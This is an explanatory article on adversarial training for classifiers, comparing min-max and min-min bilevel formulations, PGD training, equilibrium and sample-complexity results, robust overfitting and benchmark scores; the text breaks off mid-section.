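# Zero-sum and positive-sum training games: when the inner optimisation in adversarial training can help the defender

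## What the inner problem is, who controls it and when it is solved

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model dependable when somebody tampers with its inputs. The defender, who trains the model, looks for small changes to the training examples that make the model fail, then adjusts the model until it handles the changed examples. Researchers developed the method after 2013, when Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, each with colleagues, showed that slight, deliberate changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) give a wrong answer. Goodfellow recounts both discoveries in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) and claims to have coined "adversarial examples", the usual name for such inputs.

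Adversarial training nests one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem chooses the model, and the inner problem chooses the change to the data. In standard adversarial training, the inner problem selects the change that most increases the model's loss. Some variants give the inner problem a separate objective, and others let the defender use it to find changes that help the model. Papers describe these variants as "friendly", "collaborative", "unadversarial", "non-zero-sum" and "min-min". These terms seem similar but mean different things, and whether a variant produces a model that withstands a real attack depends on details the terms don't specify.

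### The outer and the inner problem

A model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, outputs $f_\theta(x)$ on an input x whose correct label is y. A loss ℓ measures how badly the output fits the label. A player may add to the input a change δ of size at most ε, called the perturbation budget. Under a per-coordinate budget, each number in the input (each pixel value, for an image) may change by at most ε.

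Nobody has labelled the changed image, so researchers reuse the original's label. This is justified only if the change is too small to turn one class into another, which is why the budget limits it. Goodfellow calls the resulting contest a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but a poor model of real attacks.

The two basic forms differ in one operation:

$$\text{min-max:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{min-min:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

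The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over examples. In the min-max form, the defender fits the model to the worst version of each example that the budget allows, and in the min-min form, to the easiest version.

Both are bilevel problems, meaning optimisation problems that contain the solution of another optimisation problem. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe the structure as a leader facing a follower. The leader commits to a decision, the follower observes it and replies with whatever serves its own objective best, and the leader has to choose with that reply in mind. In symbols, with F for the leader's objective and g for the follower's:

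$$\min_{\theta}\; F(\theta,\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta \in \arg\min_{\delta'} \; g(\theta,\delta')$$

Setting g = −F gives the min-max form, and g = F gives the min-min form. With any other g, the follower has interests of its own. Most of the disagreement in this field is about which g to use.

### Errors, surrogate losses and robust risk

A defender ultimately cares about wrong answers. The robust risk is the expected error when every input suffers the worst change within the budget:

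$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\Big]$$

The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the model errs and 0 otherwise, so R is the share of examples that an attacker with this budget can get misclassified. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) defines adversarial risk this way.

R is hard to minimise directly in training. The error jumps between 0 and 1, and a small change to the parameters usually leaves it the same, so gradient-based methods have no slope to follow. Defenders therefore minimise a smooth surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the usual surrogates are never smaller than the error, so minimising one lowers an upper bound on the error. An attacker who raises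 this bound is not guaranteed to cause an error, and their case for giving the attacker and defender separate objectives starts there.

### A linear classifier, worked through

With a linear classifier, one can solve the inner problem by hand. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier answer with the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The margin, m = y(w·x), is positive when the answer is right, and then grows as the input moves away from the boundary between the classes. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is continuous with a single kink and is at least 1 whenever the classifier errs, so it can serve as a surrogate for the classification error.

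A change δ moves the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum with one term per coordinate. Under a per-coordinate budget the inner player can set each term separately, and the most it can extract from coordinate j is ε|wⱼ|, by moving that coordinate the full distance ε in the right direction. A hostile player takes the minus sign everywhere and a helpful one the plus sign:

$$\text{worst loss} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - m + \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{best loss} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - m - \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|\Big)$$

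With weights (1, 1), input (0.5, 0.1) and label +1, the clean margin is 0.6 and the clean loss is 0.4. At ε = 0.2, the hostile player moves the input to (0.3, −0.1), where the margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.8. The helpful player moves it to (0.7, 0.3), where the margin is 1.0 and the loss is 0. The hostile player doubles the loss without causing an error, since the margin is still positive. It would need a budget above 0.3 to flip the answer, so at ε = 0.2 this input adds nothing to the robust risk.

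A second classifier, with weights (0, 6), has the same clean margin on this input, 0.6, and the same clean loss. But its absolute weights sum to 6, so the inner player can move the margin by 1.2 in either direction. The worst margin is −0.6, an error with a loss of 1.6, and the best is 1.8, with a loss of 0. A third classifier, with weights (1.2, 0), also has a clean margin of 0.6, but its worst loss is 0.64 and its best is 0.16. On this one example, a min-max defender prefers (1.2, 0), then (1, 1), then (0, 6). A min-min defender ties (1, 1) and (0, 6) for first and puts (1.2, 0) last, although an attacker can fool only the classifier with weights (0, 6).

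So, at a given clean margin, the min-max form penalises large weights and the min-min form rewards them. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) derives the same kind of penalty for networks with one hidden layer and uses it to explain why adversarial training acts as a regulariser, keeping a model's weights small. The sum of absolute weights is specific to the per-coordinate budget. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) solves the hostile hinge-loss problem for a budget in any norm, and each norm gives its own measure of weight size.

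The reward for large weights is the less familiar half, but it can be useful when training inputs are noisy. In *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty*, Bi and Zhang assume that each true input lies within a known distance of the recorded one. They let the learner shift each input, within that distance, to wherever it best fits its label. Their budget is Euclidean (it limits the straight-line length of the change), so the best loss is max(0, 1 − m − ε‖w‖), where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of the weight vector. With this budget, the best margin in the running example would be about 0.88 instead of 1.0. The outer problem keeps the standard penalty of ½‖w‖², which counteracts the inner problem's reward for large weights. Training alternates between fitting an ordinary support vector machine to the shifted points and shifting the points again. With 500 handwritten digits that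 Bi and Zhang had rotated at random, the average test error fell from 18.91% to 16.10%. This result applies only to noise, because nobody was attacking the classifier.

In *Optimistic Robust Optimization With Applications To Machine Learning*, Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov (2017) combine pessimism and optimism about the data in one problem, with a hostile disturbance and a limited budget for countering it. They prove that, for linear programs, pessimism adds a penalty on the decision variables and optimism subtracts one. In the running example, if the hostile player can change each coordinate by up to 0.2 and the defender can change each by up to 0.05, the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3 and the loss is 0.7.

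### Direction, control and timing

The terms "adversarial" and "cooperative" conflate three separate questions: whether the inner player raises or lowers the defender's loss, whether the attacker or the defender controls it, and whether it moves before or after training.

Even in standard adversarial training, the inner problem's objective, who controls it and when it is solved are separate matters. The inner player works against the defender, but the defender controls it and runs it during training to prepare for an attacker who will appear later. The real attacker may have different methods and aims from the simulated one.

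In the opposite mismatch, an attacker lowers the loss. Tao and colleagues study a "false friend" who alters the inputs used in a finished model's acceptance test, creating "hypocritical examples" that the model classifies correctly where it would otherwise have erred. The attacker solves the same inner minimisation as a helpful player would, but does so to get a bad model into use. Lowering the loss can also work as an attack on the training data. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) proves that adversarial training with a budget equal to the attacker's can still produce a robust model if the attacker perturbs the data to raise the loss, but fails if the attacker perturbs the data to make the classes easier to separate.

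Poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants, reverses the nesting. In the formulation in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020), the attacker solves the outer problem by choosing the poisoned examples, and the defender solves the inner problem by training on them, unaware that they are poisoned.

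| Who makes the change | When | Effect on the defender's loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Before training | Raises it on a chosen test input | Poisoned images that push one target image into the wrong class (Goldblum and colleagues) |
| Attacker | Before training | Lowers it on the training data | Training data with classes made easier to separate (*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*) |
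| Defender | During training | Raises it on the training data | Standard min-max adversarial training (Robey and colleagues) |
| Defender | During training | Lowers it on the training data | Noisy inputs shifted towards their labels (Bi and Zhang) |
| Attacker | After training | Raises it on new inputs | Adversarial examples (Goodfellow) |
| Attacker | After training | Lowers it on the acceptance test | Hypocritical examples (Tao and colleagues) |

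Timing also determines which side can adapt to the other, and therefore what either side can guarantee. When the attacker moves first, the defender can train on its attacks, but an attacker who moves second can study the finished model.

### Zero-sum, general-sum and positive-sum games

Goodfellow asks researchers to define the game before they study a defence, by stating the moves open to each side and how each side scores each outcome. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The min-max form is zero-sum because the hostile player tries to raise the same number that the defender tries to lower. When the hostile player in the linear example raises the loss from 0.4 to 0.8, it gains the 0.4 that the defender loses.

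In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. Goodfellow's example is an intruder who wants to get past a face-recognition system. The system has to mistake him for someone with access, so most of the mistakes that hurt the defender don't help him. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) repeats an older example of a fraudster who wants money from stolen account details rather than a bad score for an email filter.

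Neither the intruder nor the fraudster is trying to help the defender. "General-sum" (or "non-zero-sum") describes how two sets of payoffs relate and doesn't imply any goodwill between the players. Robey and colleagues propose an attacker that optimises a different function from the defender's, and they chose that function because it is better at finding errors.

In training, a positive-sum game is one in which the inner player's best move can also improve the defender's result, even if the players have different goals. Pujara and Sinha describe models of a government that pays farmers who keep their fertiliser use within a set range. The farmers still maximise their profit, and they earn as much as before while polluting less, because the government chose the incentive with their response in mind. Players in a min-min problem share a loss by construction, but that loss is measured on inputs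 the inner player has altered. The defender's result improves only if the model also does better on the inputs it will actually meet, and the false friend shows how much performance on the two kinds of input can differ.

### When the inner player has several best replies

A bilevel problem can remain ambiguous even when both objectives are specified. Suppose the inner player's only objective in the linear example is to minimise the first coordinate. It lowers that coordinate from 0.5 to 0.3, but the second coordinate can end up anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3 without affecting its objective. Across these equally optimal replies, the defender's margin rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

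Researchers resolve such ties in two ways. The optimistic version assumes that the follower picks whichever of its best replies is best for the leader, and the pessimistic version assumes that it picks the one that is worst for the leader. Here the optimistic defender plans for a loss of 0.4 and the pessimistic defender for 0.8. Even the optimistic figure is no better than the clean loss. The optimistic version does not assume that the follower would accept a worse result for itself to help the leader.

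If the inner player instead maximised the first coordinate, the loss would run from 0.4 down to 0. That game is positive-sum under the optimistic reading, but under the pessimistic reading the inner player's move doesn't help the defender.

Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025), in *Bilevel Programming Problems*, consider the extreme case of a completely indifferent follower, whose objective is constant, so that every change within the budget is a best reply. The pessimistic version of that problem is exactly the min-max problem, and the optimistic version is exactly the min-min problem. A defender can therefore arrive at either form without attributing a motive to anyone. A defender who knows nothing about how inputs will vary may choose min-max out of caution. Bi and Zhang's defender, who knows that the recorded inputs are wrong, may choose min-min in the hope of recovering the right ones.

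The choice affects how hard the problem is to solve. Pujara and Sinha note that an optimistic problem can be reduced to a single-level one under suitable convexity conditions. A pessimistic problem is harder to reduce, because the solver has to find the follower's best replies, then the worst of them for the leader, and then the leader's decision. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) therefore treats it as a problem with three levels. The linear example avoids this difficulty only because its hostile and helpful inner problems have closed-form answers.

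Benfield and colleagues accept the drawback of the pessimistic model for attacks on a finished classifier, such as spam written to evade a filter, because they see no reason for a spammer to break ties in the filter's favour. They consider optimism more reasonable for attacks on training data, where the follower is the learner, which is not set up to thwart the attacker and does not take the game into account.

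## The case for training against the worst case

Defenders seldom know which attack they will face, and a model trained against one known attack may still fail against another. Advocates of the min-max form therefore ask the defender to specify the changes an attacker might make and train on the worst of them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this case for neural networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and traced the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald.

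The main attraction of training against the worst case is the guarantee that comes with a good solution. If the worst-case loss on an input is low enough, no permitted change to that input can cause an error. For the linear classifier with weights (1, 1), the worst loss of 0.8 was low enough to rule out every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the permitted set, and it holds only if nobody has tampered with the training data. A distributional version lets the attacker shift the whole data distribution by a bounded amount, instead of each input separately.

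This depends on finding the worst change, or something close to it. The fast gradient sign method, an early method that needs little computation, takes a single step that moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues found that, when ε was large, networks trained this way overfitted to the narrow range of examples that one step produces. These networks did badly on ordinary images and had no resistance to attacks that took several steps.

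### Training with projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every coordinate a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
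3. Pull any coordinate that has moved further than ε back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Treat the result as an ordinary training example with its original label, and update the model's parameters by one gradient step.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)$$

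On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Each round therefore took eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the weight update, compared with one in ordinary training.

For a linear classifier the direction in step 2 never changes, so PGD reaches the exact worst case. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD could easily stop at a low one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their heights were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD, so that a network robust to PGD is robust to all such attackers.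 They compare this to cryptography, where a system has to withstand only attackers with limited computing power. They also concede that a much higher, isolated peak could exist without their finding it. (The height in question is that of the surrogate loss. Robey and colleagues object to climbing it at all, however well PGD does so.)

Their best network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images when they trained it without attacks. The network trained with attacks got 50.0% right against the seven-step attack used in training, and increasing the attack to 20 steps lowered its accuracy by about four points.

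Network size mattered a great deal. Small networks that could learn an accurate classifier from clean images assigned every input to the same class when trained against PGD. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues explain that a decision boundary has to be more complicated to separate whole neighbourhoods around the points than to separate only the points.

### Why the gradient at the inner maximum works

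In step 5, the defender updates the parameters to lower the worst-case loss, treating the worst change as fixed even though it depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum, justifies this shortcut. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the theorem in the form needed here.

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss at parameters θ, let δ* be a worst change there, and let g be the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to θ, holding δ* fixed. At any other parameters θ′ the attacker could still reuse δ*, so φ(θ′) is at least the loss that δ* causes at θ′. If the loss is convex in the parameters, that loss is in turn at least φ(θ) + g·(θ′ − θ). Hence

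$$\varphi(\theta') \;\ge\; \varphi(\theta) + g\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

This makes g a subgradient of the worst-case loss φ, meaning the slope of a line or plane that touches φ at θ and never rises above it. If δ* is the only worst change, g is the ordinary gradient of φ at θ.

For the linear classifier with weights (1, 1) and ε = 0.2, the attacker moves the input from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.3, −0.1), where the gradient of the hinge loss is (−0.3, 0.1). Differentiating the worst-loss formula directly gives the same gradient, (−0.5 + 0.2, −0.1 + 0.2). A training step of size 0.5 changes the weights to (1.15, 0.95) and reduces the worst loss from 0.8 to 0.75. Training on the clean input would have raised both weights, but training on the attacked input lowers the second because the attacker can reverse the sign of the second coordinate.

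When several attacks tie for worst, following the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. With weights (1.2, 0), the second coordinate doesn't affect the loss, so all permitted changes to it tie. Suppose the attacker leaves that coordinate at 0.1 and the defender adjusts only the second weight. A gradient step then raises the weight. But once the weight is positive, the attacker can increase the loss by changing the second coordinate, so the worst-case loss rises above 0.64, however small the step. If the attacker had moved the coordinate to exactly 0, the gradient would have been zero and the defender would correctly have left the weight unchanged.

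In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) prove that this problem undermines a corollary in Mądry and colleagues' paper. The corollary held that a solution of the inner problem yields a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. They give a counterexample in which an update using the gradient at an optimal adversarial example raises that loss at every learning rate. Their own method, based on what they regard as the correct reading of Danskin's theorem, increased robustness faster than PGD early in training on CIFAR-10. But PGD did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and they say that current theory can't explain why.

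Neural networks don't meet all of the theorem's conditions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists three: the loss is convex in the parameters, it is continuous in the change, and the set of permitted changes is compact (closed and bounded). A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks weren't smooth and that PGD finds only approximate maxima. They relied instead on observing that the worst-case training loss fell steadily, so the support for step 5 is mostly empirical for neural networks.

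### Best replies can cycle

Training may not converge even with exact solutions at every turn. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier with the hinge loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weights. Labels and budget work as in the linear example. Feature i has average value yμᵢ, so its average changes sign with the class, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is robust if |μᵢ| > ε. Otherwise it is non-robust, because an attacker can move its average to zero or past it.

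The attacker finds the worst change for the current classifier, then the defender finds the best classifier for the changed data, and these turns can cycle. Suppose the average input is (0.5, 0.1) for class +1 and (−0.5, −0.1) for class −1, and ε is still 0.2. The first feature is robust and the second is not. If the second weight is positive, the attacker subtracts 0.2 from the second feature in class +1 and adds 0.2 in class −1, so its averages become −0.1 and +0.1. The feature still predicts the class, but with the opposite sign, so the defender's best reply is a negative weight. The attacker then reverses its changes, the averages become +0.3 and −0.3, and the defender's best reply is a positive weight again.

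Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature can't keep its sign from one round to the next. They also show that the sequence of classifiers never converges when there are many non-robust features, the attacker's budget is more than twice each one's average, the variance is bounded and the weight penalty is strong enough. Under these conditions, the defender in every round puts substantial weight on features that the attacker controls.

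The game nevertheless has a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of fixed moves where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In it, the attacker moves each robust feature by the full ε but moves a non-robust feature only as far as zero. In the example, it subtracts 0.1 from the second feature, which then carries no information about the class. The weight penalty therefore leads the defender to give that feature zero weight, and the attacker gains nothing by perturbing it differently. The same tie made the gradient misleading above, but here the attacker chooses the perturbation that keeps the feature uninformative.

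Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to the non-robust features. The proof that the classifier is unique relies on the game being zero-sum. Swapping the perturbations of two equilibria doesn't change the value of the game, and each perturbation has only one best classifier, so the two classifiers must be identical. The perturbation need not be unique. For example, the attacker can't cause any loss on points far from the boundary, so every allowed perturbation of those points is equally good.

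A defender can reach this classifier by substituting the closed-form worst-case change into the objective and minimising the result, instead of alternating with the attacker. Balcan and colleagues compared the two procedures on artificial data with one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time and many weak, non-robust features. Alternation gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while the closed-form method gave 70% on both. On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with a budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was around 80% with the closed-form method and 20% with alternation.

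These proofs don't predict how ordinary PGD training behaves, because they assume that each player finds its exact best reply every time. Mądry and colleagues' defender takes only one small gradient step before the attacker moves again. When Balcan and colleagues limited the defender to one gradient step per round on MNIST, alternation did about as well as the closed form. A second step lowered its robust accuracy by about 10 points and a third by almost 20. So replying too thoroughly to each attack hurts the defender, at least with a linear model. It is unknown whether networks behave the same way, since no closed form exists for them.

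### Why robustness needs more data

Even when the optimisation succeeds, the resulting robustness may not carry over to new data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack. On attacked test images its accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower. They also proved that, in a simple theoretical model, no algorithm can avoid such a gap.

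In this model, each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. An input with label y is yθ* plus random noise, where θ* has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation of order d^(1/4), which is much larger. A single coordinate is therefore of little use for identifying the class, but all the coordinates together identify it easily. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as the weight vector w.

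A single example is enough to bring the ordinary error below 1%. For a robust error below 1% against per-coordinate changes of size ε, the number of examples n that a learner needs satisfies, with constants c and c′,

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

The upper limit holds for the averaging learner when ε is at most ¼ and not too close to zero, while the lower limit holds for every learning algorithm and every kind of classifier. With less data than the lower limit, the expected robust error is essentially ½, no better than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

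The penalty ε Σ|wⱼ| from the linear example explains where √d comes from. After n examples, each coordinate of w consists of a true part of about 1 and noise of about d^(1/4)/√n. On a typical input, the true parts add up to a margin of about d, while the noise mostly cancels out. The noise doesn't cancel in the penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. As long as noise dominates the weights, the attacker can reduce the margin by about ε·d·d^(1/4)/√n, so the margin stays positive only when n exceeds ε²√d. For a fixed ε, a hundredfold increase in dimension therefore requires about ten times the data, although one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

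This result is about one kind of data, and Schmidt and colleagues also analysed another, in which every input coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate on unaltered inputs. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 undoes small changes, so it needs no extra data to be robust. MNIST is close to this case because its pixels are mostly black or white, which may be why robustness was so much easier to achieve there than on CIFAR-10.

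### Filling the gap with unlabelled data

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that much of the extra data needn't have labels. Robustness requires a model's answer to stay the same in the neighbourhood of an input, and one can check that without knowing the right answer. They rescaled the Gaussian model so that n₀ labelled examples give reasonable ordinary accuracy, and proved that these amounts of data suffice when ε²√(d/n₀) is large enough:

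| Goal | Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error of at most 1/3 | n₀ | None |
| Robust error of at most 0.1%, from labels alone | 4n₀ε²√(d/n₀) | None |
| Robust error of at most 0.1%, with self-training | n₀ | 288n₀ε²√(d/n₀) |

Self-training means fitting a first classifier to the labelled data, using it to label the rest, and fitting a second classifier to those guesses. Many of the guesses are wrong, but a wrong label only makes one example count against the average. As long as right guesses clearly outnumber wrong ones, the signal remains and the noise still averages out. Irrelevant data is a bigger problem than wrong labels. If only a share α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to the task, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant ones.

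For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues trained the first classifier normally and the second adversarially. The second classifier's loss was the usual cross-entropy plus a term for how far an attacker could shift its predictions within the budget. With 500,000 unlabelled images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best comparable earlier method. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, replacing the first classifier's guessed labels with true ones raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion, finding that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

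The defender in these experiments helps the model by choosing its training data, but the inner problem is as adversarial as before, and it has to be. Carmon and colleagues also ran self-training on the same 500,000 images without attacks, and that model classified 96.4% of clean images correctly but 0% under attack.

### Robust overfitting

More training on the same data can make a model less robust. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe robust overfitting as a decline in robustness on test data while the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady. A defender who tracks only those two measures won't notice it. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several remedies, such as smoothing the model during training or changing how it treats the adversarial examples that drive the overfitting.

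Theory accounts for some of this. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) bounds the gap between training and test performance for a group of learners that train without a central server. The bound grows with the attacker's budget and the number of training steps, as earlier bounds for a single learner do. This is consistent with robust overfitting, but the proof needs a convex loss, and the experiments used logistic regression.

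For networks with ReLU units, *S2O* (2026) builds on a bound by Xiao and colleagues. Let the network have L hidden layers of h units and weight matrices Wₗ, let inputs have length at most B, and let there be N training examples. With probability at least 1 − p,

$$R \;\le\; \hat R_\gamma + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi+\ln(LN/p)}{\gamma^2N}}\right), \qquad \Phi=\prod_{l}\|W_l\|_2^2\;\sum_{l}\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}$$

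Here R is the robust risk, and R̂_γ is the share of training examples whose margin an attacker can push below γ. ‖Wₗ‖₂ is the most that layer l can stretch its input, and ‖Wₗ‖_F measures the overall size of the layer's weights. The bound is tighter with more data, larger margins and smaller weights.

The budget appears explicitly only in B + ε. When ε is small compared with the inputs, that term hardly differs from the one for ordinary learning, so the 50-point gap on CIFAR-10 would have to come from the margins and the weights. The product in Φ is also a problem, because it reaches about a million if each of ten layers can double the length of its input. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that bounds of this general type are often vacuous for networks with more parameters than they need, meaning that the guaranteed error rate is too high to be informative.

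### Generated data and current scores

Huang and colleagues judge that more data is arguably still the most effective remedy for robust overfitting, and the defender can now generate it. The defender trains a diffusion model on only the original dataset. This model learns to turn random noise into realistic images. The defender then uses it to generate up to 50 million new images and runs adversarial training on the enlarged set. Huang and colleagues found that also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations further improved both clean and robust accuracy. They attribute the two gains to different changes in what the classifier learns.

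RobustBench, the usual leaderboard for such models, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In its CIFAR-10 track, where attacks can change each pixel by up to 8/255, a fast training method from 2020 has 43.21% robust accuracy and a 2023 model trained with generated images has 70.69% (*Auto-ART*, 2026). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a top score of 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images, although the newest models in that track date from 2024. Mądry and colleagues used different attacks, so their 45.8% is only roughly comparable. The best model on the list still fails on about a quarter of test images under a change that most people wouldn't notice.

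Bunzel's main interest is the price in ordinary accuracy. He compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of models trained without attacks:

| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below an ordinary model of the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
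| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in Euclidean length | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces performance, though for about half of the models Bunzel had to use a related design for the comparison. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the other gaps change by about half a point or less.

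Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In Balcan and colleagues' artificial data, the robust classifier scored 70% instead of 100% because it had to ignore features that were informative but easy to attack. Some of the loss seems to come from a shortage of data, since Carmon and colleagues' extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy, and *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports the same benefit from self-training in regression. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) show in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that adversarial training may even produce a less robust model than ordinary training does when samples are small and the changes are large enough to see.

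More data and larger models won't take the score to 100%. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an earlier scaling study on CIFAR-10 put the plateau near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. The original label is no longer clearly right for those images, so a defender who keeps it is training the model to make a mistake.

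## The case for an attacker with its own objective

A real attacker wants a wrong answer and doesn't care how high the model's loss is, but the simulated attacker in standard adversarial training tries to raise the loss. Robey and colleagues object that the loss is only an upper bound on the error, so a defender can limit the error by lowering the loss, but an attacker who raises it may not cause more errors. They therefore give the attacker its own objective, which is still hostile to the defender.

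### The highest loss may not be an error

Suppose an attacker can make a ten-class model produce either of two outputs. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, so the model is right, with a cross-entropy loss of −ln 0.11, or 2.21. The second gives the true class 0.49 and one other class 0.51, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks the first output, and the defender then trains on an example that the model already classifies correctly.

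Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, whereas an error depends on whether some rival has more. If the model is right, the true class has at least 1/K of the probability, where K is the number of classes, so the loss is at most ln K. If the model is wrong, the true class has at most half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. With ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore belong to a right answer or a wrong one. With 1,000 classes the ambiguous range extends to 6.91. With two classes it disappears, which is why the linear classifier gave no hint of the problem. (Since an error can have a loss as low as 0.69, cross-entropy bounds the error only with logarithms to base 2, which amounts to dividing by ln 2. The attacker's choice stays the same.)

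If a defender gets the highest loss within the budget below 0.69 on some input, there are no errors within the budget there, because that loss is at least as high as the loss at any error. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the usual surrogate voids all guarantees about the trained model's robustness. The surrogate is a problem in the ambiguous range, where the attacker may give the defender the wrong example to train on.

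Using the cross-entropy as the attacker's objective also makes tests too lenient. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with PGD classified 45.9% of test images correctly against 40 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy, but only 43.6% against ten steps of the attack that Robey and colleagues designed. For networks trained with TRADES and MART, two popular refinements of adversarial training, the difference was about 3.5 percentage points.

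### An attacker that maximises the gap between scores

A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest. For a wrong class j, Robey and colleagues define the negative margin as the gap between its score and the true class's:

$$M_j(\delta) = f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y$$

The gap is positive when class j beats the true class. Their attacker maximises it over both the change and the wrong class, and the defender minimises the ordinary cross-entropy at the result:

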